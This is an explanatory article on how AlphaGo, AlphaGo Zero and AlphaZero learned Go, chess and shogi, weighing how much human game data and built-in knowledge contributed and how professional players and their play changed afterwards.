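# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as a precedent for surpassing humans without human data

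## AlphaGo's start from human games, and Move 37 (2015 to 2016)

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero are programs that play board games at a level no human can match. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, published them in 2017 and 2018. Each program learned without human games, starting with random moves and improving by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessor, AlphaGo, which had begun by learning to predict the moves of strong human players.

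People often cite AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as a precedent for several claims about AI in general. One is that a system can surpass people without human data. A stronger claim is that human data holds a system back. Some go further and argue that the same method will work on problems much less tidy than a board game. A result can support the first claim while giving little support to the others, so it matters what each program learned from. This section starts with their predecessor, AlphaGo.

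### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns putting black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones never move, but a player captures an opposing group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Go is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other side's loss, and it involves no luck or hidden information.

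In principle, a computer could solve a game like Go by following every possible line of play to the end and working backwards. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, gives Go about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes a tree of roughly 10^360 positions (Dean, 2026, *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*), while the observable universe has an estimated 10^80 atoms.

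Chess is also too big to search completely. Chess programs got round this by looking some moves ahead and scoring the positions they reached with a handmade formula, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that way in 1997. Nobody had found a formula that worked for Go. The best Go programs relied instead on Monte Carlo tree search, a lookahead method that repeatedly explores promising continuations and favours moves that keep scoring well. They estimated who was winning using rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. This got them to strong amateur level, where they stayed for years. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, experts thought grandmaster play was at least ten years off.

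### Training on human games, then on self-play

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. A policy network gives each legal move a probability of being chosen, so the search can concentrate on a few candidates. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the search can stop before the end of the game.

The team first used supervised learning to train a 13-layer policy network to predict human moves. The training data was 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, by players ranked between 6 and 9 dan (dan are the upper grades in Go, with separate scales for amateurs and professionals). Training took about three weeks on 50 graphics chips. On positions it had not seen before, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other research group. The team also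 trained a much cruder policy for the rollouts. It matched the human's move only 24.2% of the time, but took two microseconds to choose a move, compared with three milliseconds for the full network.

The team then used reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a reward, in this case winning or losing the game. They copied the policy network and trained the copy through self-play, in which it played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training adjusted the network's weights to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's moves less likely. Picking the opponent at random from a pool of past versions kept the network from specialising in beating its latest version. This stage took a day and about 1.3 million games.

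AlphaGo's self-play network beat the imitation network it had started from in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it also won 85% of games against Pachi, an open-source program of amateur 2 dan strength that ran 100,000 simulations per move. Silver and colleagues compare this with 11% for the previous best network trained only on human games. That was an older 12-layer network, which Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) had tested against Pachi in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Dean mistakenly attributes the 11% to AlphaGo's own imitation network before self-play.

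AlphaGo's imitation network was probably much better than that. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. On the scale in the AlphaGo paper, a lead of 230 points means winning about 79% of the time. The imitation network without any search rated 1,517 and Pachi rated 1,298, which would make the network a clear favourite before any self-play. The jump from 11% to 85% therefore overstates what self-play contributed, and the head-to-head result is the better measure.

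The team trained the value network last. They first used complete human games, but the network memorised the results, and its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so a network learns much less from a million positions taken from a few games than from a million taken from separate games. The team then generated 30 million new games and took one position from each, which brought the errors to 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones. The imitation network played the first part of each game, followed by one random move for variety, and the self-play network played the rest, so human habits still shaped which positions the value network was trained on.

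### How the search chose a move

When it was AlphaGo's turn, the program ran a large number of simulations from the current position. Each simulation walked down the tree of possible moves, and at every step it took the move with the highest total of Q + u. Q is the average result of the earlier simulations that went through that move. The bonus u is

u = c × P × √(total visits to the position) / (1 + visits to this move)

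where c is a constant and P is the prior, the probability the policy network gives a move before any search. The bonus sends early simulations towards moves with high priors, and it shrinks as a move collects visits, so that results count for more and more.

Each simulation moved down the tree until it reached a position the search had not yet evaluated. The value network scored that position, a rollout played the game to the end from there, and the program averaged the two scores with equal weight. It then used the average to update Q for every move on the path to that position. When the search time ran out, AlphaGo played the move with the most visits.

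AlphaGo's value network, rollouts and policy network each contributed to its strength. On a single machine, the full program was rated 2,890. Its rating fell to 2,416 without the value network, to 2,177 without rollouts, and to 2,077 when a simple pattern-matching policy replaced the policy network.

AlphaGo's priors came from the imitation network, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues tried both and found that AlphaGo did better with the weaker one. They thought this was "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", while reinforcement learning pushes a network towards the single best move. This explanation is plausible because when a network puts nearly all its probability on one move, the search rarely visits the alternatives and has little chance to correct the network's mistakes. The value network, however, worked better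 when it was trained on the stronger network's games. The finished program therefore used human examples to suggest candidate moves, but much of its judgement about positions came from self-play.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. In October 2015 it played Fan Hui, the European champion and a professional 2 dan, and won the formal match 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional at full-size Go without a handicap. Fan won two of the five faster informal games they also played. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo* describes AlphaGo's early play as often recognisably human, with established openings.

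### The Lee Sedol match and Move 37

Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, was a much harder opponent. He played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, in five games with two hours of thinking time each plus overtime. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. In his match diary, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis (2016) described the last game as close until the very end, when Lee resigned after 280 moves.

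The most famous move, Move 37, came in game two, when AlphaGo played black. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone on the side facing the centre, which presses the opponent towards the edge. Players learn from childhood to play shoulder hits on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo played this one on the fifth. Players usually object that a shoulder hit so far from the edge lets the opponent take too much safe territory between the stone and the edge.

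David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, was in Seoul. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), he recalled that Go players were so shocked that they suspected the operator had misplaced the stone. Marc Lanctot, also on the team, told Dharna and colleagues about the reaction in DeepMind's London office, where Lucas Baker was explaining the games to colleagues. Baker stopped, taken aback, and said he would not expect to see the move in a human game. The people in the room, including some who had helped build AlphaGo, could not immediately tell whether it had played well, and for an hour or two they were unsure how the game would turn out. Fan Hui, by then an adviser to the team, was also puzzled, but after about ten seconds he saw how the stone worked with the black stones already on the board.

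Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before responding to the move, and he lost the game. He said afterwards that he had considered AlphaGo a machine that calculated probabilities, but that this move changed his mind. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

Silver, who helped build AlphaGo, called Move 37 brilliant and credited it with winning the game. But AlphaGo won three other games in the match without a comparable move. Silver also said that human players now regard the move as reasonable, which is better evidence of its quality than the result of one game.

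### What "1 in 10,000" measures

In a post after the match, Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000. Dean explains that this is the probability the imitation network gave the move. It estimates how often a strong human player would choose that point in that position. It does not measure how good the move was, since a blunder could easily have the same probability, and it is not the chance that AlphaGo would play the move. Google DeepMind has made the figure easier to misread by giving it as the chance of the move "being used", without mentioning a human.

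With 36 moves already played, about 325 points on the board were open, so a random pick would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of matching the move. The network's estimate of 1 in 10,000 was about thirty times lower. The exact figure deserves some caution, though. The published version of the network was trained on games between strong players on an internet server, who were not a representative sample of Lee's peers. And its 57% accuracy measures how often its first choice matched the human move, which doesn't show that it could tell a 1 in 10,000 move from a 1 in 2,000 move.

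A low prior delays a move in the search without ruling it out. In the Fan Hui match the constant c was 5, so an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 had a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the position and 0.5 after a million, on a scale where a certain win is +1 and a certain loss is −1. At some point a simulation tries the move, and if the results are good, Q rises and more simulations try it.

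Something like this presumably happened with Move 37. AlphaGo played the move with the most visits, so the evaluations must have been good enough to make up for the tiny prior. Silver and colleagues wrote their paper before the match, about an earlier version of the program. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* list the paper's program as version 13 and the one that played in Seoul as version 18. For one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, the paper shows the priors, the value network's estimates, the rollout results and the share of simulations each move received. For Move 37, Google's post on the Lee match gives only the probability that a human would play it. Neither account shows whether the value network or the rollouts favoured the move, or how close the second choice came.

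### Move 78 and the loss in game four

At move 78 of game four, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones. Google gave the move, which became known as "God's Touch", a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same as Move 37. AlphaGo played badly after that, and Lee won the game.

According to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025), Silver cancelled the next day's plans so that the team could look for a fault in the program, but they found none. Ioannis Antonoglou, a team member, told IT Brew that the bug was Lee's move. The search rule may explain how one move could do so much damage. AlphaGo used priors for its opponent's replies as well as for its own moves, so a reply to which the imitation network gave a very low probability would get few simulations, and the program could choose a move without adequately examining that reply. This explanation is an inference from the published design,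 and Antonoglou's remark does not confirm it.

People do play 1 in 10,000 moves, though rarely. Lee Sedol played one, Move 78, under time pressure against the strongest opponent he had ever faced.

### What the move is evidence for

Writers now use Move 37 to support broad claims about AI. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, wrote that it showed AI's potential and signalled that the techniques for real scientific problems had arrived. Dharna and colleagues cite it as evidence that learning from reward can create new knowledge. The person who posted the question *What was so great about Move 37* on the forum LessWrong admitted to frequently using the move as shorthand for AI that has effective ideas no human would consider, often implying more specifically that reinforcement learning has a "secret sauce" which imitation could never replicate.

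Move 37 shows that a system can start from human games and go beyond them. AlphaGo played the move even though the part of it that imitated people gave the move a very low probability. Reinforcement learning is only part of the explanation. The value network learned from self-play, but half of each evaluation came from rollouts, and the rollout policy had learned from human moves. The system also relied heavily on tree search, a method much older than AlphaGo.

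Move 37 provides no evidence that training without human games works. AlphaGo's self-play network began as a copy of the network trained to imitate human moves, and in the published design, priors learned from human games guided every search. Without human games, AlphaGo might have been just as strong or stronger, or it might never have got past beginner level. The only way to find out was to train again from random play without them, which DeepMind did next with AlphaGo Zero.

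## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without human games (2017 to 2018)

In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described AlphaGo Zero in the *Nature* paper *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. AlphaGo had used tree search mainly to choose its moves in matches. AlphaGo Zero also searched during training, and its network learned to predict the moves the search would choose.

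### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, where AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. The input is the current position, the seven positions before it and the colour to play. One output, p, gives every move a probability. The other, v, estimates the result on a scale from −1 (the player to move will lose) to +1 (the player to move will win). Training starts from random weights and repeats these steps:

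1. The program plays against itself. Before each move it runs a search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search uses p as its priors and v to score positions, with no rollouts.
2. The program turns the visit counts into probabilities, π. A move that received 400 of 1,600 visits gets 0.25. For the first 30 moves of a game the program picks at random according to π, so that the games vary, and after that it plays the most visited move.
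3. When the game ends, the rules determine who won. The program stores every position with its π and with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring p closer to π and v closer to z, using positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it takes over the self-play.

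The quantity that training tries to make small is the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + λ‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network gave v = 0.2 for a position that the player went on to win (z = 1), the error is 0.64. The term −Σ π(a) log p(a) sums over all moves a and is smallest when p equals π. The last term, scaled by a small constant λ, penalises large weights θ, which discourages memorising.

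The loop works because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network suggests without search. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) explains that the search makes new self-play games slightly better than the games already in the training data. Training on them improves the network, which makes the next search stronger. The recorded winner keeps training tied to actual results, since it is determined by the rules of the game and not by the network's own evaluation.

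### How the search corrects the network

AlphaGo Zero kept AlphaGo's rule for choosing moves in simulations, which selects the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the move's average result so far, and U is a bonus equal to c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N), where P is the move's prior and N is its number of visits.

Suppose the constant c is 1 and a position has had 100 visits. Move A has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and a Q of 0.52. Move B has a prior of only 0.01 and a single visit, but that visit went well and its Q is 0.60. Their scores are:

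- A: 0.52 + 0.5 × 10 / 81 ≈ 0.58
- B: 0.60 + 0.01 × 10 / 2 = 0.65

If no other move scores higher, the next simulation goes to B. If that simulation returns a poor result of 0.30, B's average drops to 0.45 and its score to about 0.48, and the search goes back to A. If the results stay good, B keeps collecting visits. Suppose B finishes with 640 of the 1,600 visits. Its training target is then 0.40, although the network had given it a probability of 0.01. Training slightly raises the network's probability for B in this position and similar ones. Once that probability reaches 0.10, B's starting bonus is ten times what it was, so later searches try B much sooner.

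The correction can also fail. If B's single visit had returned 0.40, its score would have been 0.45, and with A steady at 0.52 the search would not have tried B again until the position had roughly 800 visits. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) noticed while developing KataGo, an independent Go program that learns in a similar way, that a good move could go undiscovered because its first evaluation was bad. KataGo therefore forces some extra visits. AlphaGo Zero relied on random noise, which made up a quarter of the priors for the move about to be played and occasionally gave a neglected move a large boost.

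### Results in Go

The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol in Seoul. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the time limits of that match and won 100–0. It ran on one machine with 4 TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

Silver and colleagues published games from different stages of the training run. After 3 hours, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of territory, influence and keeping groups alive. It also rediscovered standard corner sequences, and later came to prefer some variations that professionals had not known. Surprisingly, it understood ladders only much later in training. Ladders are long forced chases that can cross the whole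 board, and people learn them in their first lessons.

The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master was an unpublished DeepMind program that had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017. On the paper's Elo scale, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, compared with 4,858 for Master, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 3,144 for the version that beat Fan Hui. When AlphaGo Zero played the move its network ranked first, without searching, its rating was 3,055. That is close to the version that beat Fan Hui, which did search, but more than 2,000 points below the full program.

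AlphaGo Zero's training took only three days because many games ran at once. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, 4.9 million games played one after another would take about nine years, so on average more than a thousand must have been in progress at a time. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes an open reimplementation by Facebook researchers, notes that the AlphaGo Zero paper does not report how many machines generated the games, so the total computation is unknown.

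### AlphaZero: the same method for three games

Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They published a fuller account, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science* in December 2018.

Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero predicted the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess and shogi games can end in draws. It also updated one network continually, without AlphaGo Zero's 400-game test. AlphaGo Zero had rotated and reflected each Go position to get eight equivalent training positions, but AlphaZero made no use of the board's symmetry. AlphaZero kept nearly all its settings the same across the three games but trained a separate network for each.

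AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. It won 155, lost 6 and drew 839, a score of about 57% if a draw counts as half a point. It also won matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong library of openings. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion.

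In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. DeepMind did not report a match against the much stronger 40-day version. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero used 2,048. The result shows that the method works without exploiting the symmetry of the Go board, but it is weaker evidence that AlphaZero was the better algorithm.

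### What the comparisons isolate

AlphaGo Zero beat programs that had learned from human games, but those programs differed from it in other ways too.

| Opponent | Use of human games | Network design | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Outcome for AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Starting point, then self-play | Older | Yes | Won 100–0 |
| Imitation-only network | All of its training | Same | No | Stronger within 24 hours |
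| AlphaGo Master | Starting point, then self-play | Same | Yes | Won 89–11 |

The 100–0 result against AlphaGo Lee is the most famous but the least informative about human data. AlphaGo Zero used a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train. To measure the effect of network design, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to the residual design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The 40-day AlphaGo Zero led AlphaGo Lee by 1,446 points. The gains may not add up the same way in a different program, but a better network could account for a large part of that lead.

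The imitation-only network was a fairer opponent because it had the same design as AlphaGo Zero's. It learned from games on KGS, the server that had supplied AlphaGo's human games. In professional games, its first choice matched the human move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero after three days of training and 51.3% after 40. AlphaGo Zero still became the stronger player within a day, so predicting strong players' moves is a different skill from winning. AlphaGo Zero was also better at predicting who won the professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the manuscript reverses this result, but the table is clear.) The human-trained network did not go on to train through self-play, so the test compares self-play with imitation alone. It does not show whether starting from human games would help or hurt a program that then trained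 by self-play.

*Learning to Play* argues that self-play made training faster as well as better, because a learner that faces an equally weak opponent gets examples in order from easy to hard. This may help explain why self-play works from a random start, but it is less convincing as an explanation of speed. The imitation-only network was stronger at first, and Silver and colleagues write that self-play needed a few more hours than training on human data. AlphaGo Zero trained faster than AlphaGo Lee, which took months, but it also changed the network and the training method, so dropping the human games may not explain the difference.

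AlphaGo Master comes closest to the missing experiment. It used the same network architecture, search and reinforcement learning as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games. However, it also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted input features and rollouts. The paper's description of Master gives neither the size of its network nor the number of games it played in training. Its loss to AlphaGo Zero is consistent with the idea that human games hold a program back, but it could equally well be explained by rollouts that made its evaluations worse or by a smaller network.

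A proper test would run the same self-play training twice, changing only whether it starts from random weights or from weights trained on human games. Neither DeepMind paper reports such a test, and related studies of other games don't answer the question either. Wang, Preuss and Plaat (2020), in *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements*, used extra search techniques and no human data to give self-play a head start in three small board games. Czech (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crazyhouse*, started with a human-trained network for Crazyhouse, a chess variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. After a million self-play games, the program beat Stockfish with 61 wins, 36 losses and 3 draws. Czech's goals were to match Stockfish, study openings and train one network on several variants, and a comparison with a random start was not among the thesis's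 research questions.

Training on human data does not necessarily keep a program at human level. Master started from human games and won 60–0 against top professionals. An earlier version of Czech's program learned entirely from 569,537 human games and used search when it played. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) reports that this version beat 12 of the 13 entrants in a 2017 computer championship. Silver and colleagues wrote only that human data "may impose a ceiling" on a system, a more careful claim than many people who cite them make.

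### Did either program play people?

Neither the *Nature* paper nor the *Science* paper reports a match against a human player. Silver and colleagues inferred from results against other programs that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were superhuman. In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, and then Master. In chess, programs had been better than people for two decades, and in shogi the best programs had recently beaten human champions. The researchers also used the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to anchor their Elo scale, because ratings based only on games between AlphaGo versions came out unrealistically high.

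This is strong evidence, though A beating B and B beating C does not guarantee that A beats C. Tian and colleagues tested the method directly against people with ELF OpenGo, a program that learned without human games in much the same way. An early version won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The professionals had unlimited time, while the program had 50 seconds a move on a single graphics chip. That version came from an experimental mix of the two DeepMind methods, and the team changed the code during training, so nobody can reproduce it exactly. A later version, about 150 Elo points stronger, came from a documented run on 2,000 graphics chips. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned ladders slowly, and it never fully mastered them.

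Other groups have also trained Go programs to surpass people without using human games, so the evidence for this result does not come only from DeepMind. Leela Zero, a volunteer project, reached superhuman strength with computing power donated by members of the public. KataGo started from random play and surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. Wu estimates that this took about a fiftieth of the computation used for ELF OpenGo.

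### What "without human data" leaves in

DeepMind called the training tabula rasa, or "blank slate". Silver and colleagues list the knowledge that AlphaGo Zero did have:

- the exact rules, which let the search work out the position after any sequence of moves and showed which moves were legal
- a scoring method that gives a clear result even when a game stops early
- the board's grid, which the network's input copied as a 19 by 19 image
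- the symmetries of Go: rotations and reflections, and swapping the colours

AlphaGo Zero did not even use the rule, found in all earlier Go programs, that stops a player from filling in the spaces that keep its own stones safe. AlphaZero also stopped using rotations and reflections of the board, but it still needed the rules of each game, a way to encode the moves, and a typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random noise.

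In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that DeepMind's Go program was far from a blank slate. He attributes an agent's abilities to built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A true blank slate would have almost nothing except experience. DeepMind's programmers, however, had built in the tree search and chosen convolutional layers, which recognise the same pattern anywhere on the board. Marcus contrasted this with DeepMind's earlier Atari system, which received only the screen, the score and the joystick moves, with no rules and no tree search. He suspected, without giving evidence, that DeepMind had tried that system on Go and failed. He concluded that the Go results show the power of building in the right things.

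The best reply is that Marcus and DeepMind were mostly discussing different claims. DeepMind's new result was that a program could learn to play without human games or strategy, and nothing on the list is advice about good moves. The main built-in tools are also fairly general. Convolution suits chess poorly, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move, yet AlphaZero used the same network design for chess, shogi and Go. Marcus cited the special handling of Go's symmetries as an example of human knowledge in the system, but AlphaZero did not use these symmetries, even in Go, and still beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. He also thought a change of board size might mean retraining from scratch, but Wu later trained a single KataGo network to play on many sizes.

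Marcus was right about the search and the rules, however. Search accounts for more than 2,000 of AlphaGo Zero's Elo points, and in this design it depends on a perfect simulator of the game, which the rules provide. DeepMind's later MuZero learned a substitute for the simulator. The rules also determine who wins each game, so the results used for training are always correct. Human knowledge of Go still helped, too. Wu found that KataGo learned noticeably faster with some game-specific inputs, and when it was also trained to predict the final score and who would own each point. Marcus accepted that AlphaZero's machinery may well be enough for superhuman play in "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games", but he saw no reason to assume that it would be enough for other hard problems.

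## How professional players judged the new styles of play (2016 to 2026)

Fan Hui, the first professional to lose to AlphaGo, thought its play looked fairly human. He told *Nature* that if nobody had told him, he might have taken his opponent for a real person, "a little strange, but a very strong player". Scientific American reprinted the interview in January 2016 as *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Toby Manning, who refereed the match, could not tell from the moves which player was the computer. He did find it inhuman that AlphaGo took less time than Fan, and it seemed calmer than a person and reluctant to start fights. Both men knew which side AlphaGo had played, so this was not a blind test, but their impression fits how that version worked, because its candidate moves came from a network trained on human games.

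AlphaGo Zero had no such network. Its games therefore showed which human ideas a program would find for itself, and which it would reject.

### Go: familiar corners and early invasions

Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, wrote that computers "tell us that humans are completely wrong". According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, he was referring to AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games. When AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, Ke wrote on the social network Weibo that a purely self-taught AlphaGo was the strongest, and that humans seemed superfluous to its progress.

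Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association were more reassuring in a commentary that *Nature* published with the AlphaGo Zero paper. They thought the program's openings and endgames had largely converged with human ones, which suggested that people had been on the right track. They were puzzled by the middle game, where AlphaGo Zero seemed to make small gains and losses and still come out slightly ahead. The move chosen by AlphaGo Zero's network matched the professional's in about half of all positions. This supports their view over Ke's, because so much overlap would be unlikely if professionals were completely wrong.

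The best-known departure from human habits was the early 3-3 invasion. Players often claim a corner with a stone on the 4-4 point, four lines in from each edge. This leaves the opponent room to invade at the 3-3 point and make a small, safe territory in the corner. Teachers used to warn against invading early because the invader gets only a few points, while the defender gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board, and a wall is worth most when the board is nearly empty.

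AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero both invaded at 3-3 in the opening. They tended to leave out a pair of exchanges along the edge that people usually played to finish the sequence. Those exchanges make the defender's wall solid. Without them, the wall has gaps the invader can attack later, so it is worth less than players had assumed. Professionals soon adopted the idea, and early 3-3 invasions are now common.

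Since Master played them too, a program did not have to do without human games to discover them.

### Chess and shogi: sacrifices and exposed kings

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) report in *AlphaZero* that, in chess, the program found common human openings by itself, along with standard ideas about protecting the king and arranging pawns. Players were more surprised by how little weight it seemed to give to material, the total value of a side's pieces.

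By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. People mostly give up material when they can see what they will get for it within a few moves. AlphaZero often gave it up for an advantage that lasted the whole game. For example, it might sacrifice a pawn in a way that leaves an enemy bishop stuck behind the opponent's own pawns for the next 30 moves. The opponent is then a point ahead, but AlphaZero has an extra bishop where the main fighting takes place.

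Long-term benefits were hard for traditional chess programs to evaluate. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played searched about 60 million positions a second and scored them with a handcrafted formula that gave heavy weight to material. If a benefit came too late for the search to reach, only the formula could account for it. AlphaZero searched only about 60,000 positions a second, but its value network was trained on the results of complete games, so its evaluation could reflect a benefit still 40 moves away.

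Garry Kasparov was delighted that AlphaZero had a dynamic style "much like my own". Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who studied thousands of its games with Natasha Regan for the book *Game Changer*, compared the experience to finding the secret notebooks of a great player from the past. By contrast, Peter Heine Nielsen, who coached the world champion Magnus Carlsen, said after the first games were published in 2017 that he had always wondered how a superior species would play chess if it landed on Earth and showed people, and that he felt he now knew.

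Sadler was mainly comparing AlphaZero with other chess programs, which he said could play aimlessly when a position offered nothing concrete to calculate. Compared with them, AlphaZero looked more human. DeepMind chose the quotes from Kasparov and Sadler for its announcement, so they are not a fair sample of opinion. However, Sadler and Regan had looked at far more games than most critics.

In shogi, Yoshiharu Habu, the only player to have held all seven major titles, singled out AlphaZero's tendency to move its king to the centre of the board. Players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own, so an exposed king may be attacked from almost anywhere, and people normally shelter it behind other pieces. Habu thought AlphaZero's king looked in danger, yet the program stayed in control.

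Silver and colleagues attribute AlphaZero's style to its freedom from "the norms of human play". That may be part of the reason, but AlphaZero also differed from Stockfish in its search and in having a neural network.

### Whether professionals play better now

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professional Go players had learned from programs, using 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The study covered the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, the researchers used KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after that move and after the move KataGo would have chosen. A smaller gap meant a better move.

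The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. The researchers also identified the novel move in each game, the first to produce a sequence of moves that nobody in the database had played before. Novel moves should come later as a database grows, and they did until 2016, but then they began to come earlier.

Novel moves improved the most. Before AI, they scored on average 0.61 points below other moves on the quality index. Afterwards, novel moves gained 1.11 points and other moves gained 0.60, so the difference shrank to about 0.09.

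Memorising the programs' moves must have helped players in the opening, but it can't explain all of their improvement. Shin and colleagues found that about 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved as well. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better right after an opponent had strayed from KataGo's recommendations.

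The study has two weaknesses. It used KataGo to judge play, and many professionals train with KataGo, so players who learned to choose the moves it rates highly would score higher even where those ratings are wrong. It also compares play before and after 2017, and other things may have changed around then. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that helps with the second problem. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. A small group can improve without the change reaching statistical significance, but the contrast still suggests that the programs caused the improvement.

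The same review cites research by Choi and colleagues that dates the start of the improvement to early 2017, when a free Go program based on deep learning came out. Moves improved by over half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, and younger players gained the most. AlphaGo Zero was published in October 2017, so it cannot have caused the first gains. These studies show that people learn from very strong programs, but not that a program has to be self-taught to be worth learning from.

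### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach people concepts that AlphaZero had learned but humans had not. Their study, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, first appeared in 2023 and was published in *PNAS* in 2025. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that distinguished its chosen line of play from worse lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

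The researchers then kept only the candidate concepts that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it got better at related ones. A concept counted as new if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and attempted a fresh set. All four did better on the fresh set.

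The four grandmasters' improvement on the puzzles is good evidence that AlphaZero's network contains ideas that the best human players can pick up from examples, without anyone putting them into words. But the sample was very small, and no control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to the puzzles. The study also counted AlphaZero's move as the right answer, and it did not test whether the grandmasters went on to win more games.

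### Lee Sedol's retirement and training with AI

Lee Sedol retired in November 2019. He told the South Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told *The New York Times* that he had stopped enjoying the game after losing to AI. He had been more hopeful just after his 2016 match against AlphaGo, when, as Shin and colleagues quote him, he said that it had made him question human creativity and realise that he had to study Go more. According to a post in the TalkChess forum thread *Article - AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think*, he appeared at a tenth-anniversary event in Seoul in March 2026, which the company behind it billed as a move from "confrontation" with AI to "collaboration".

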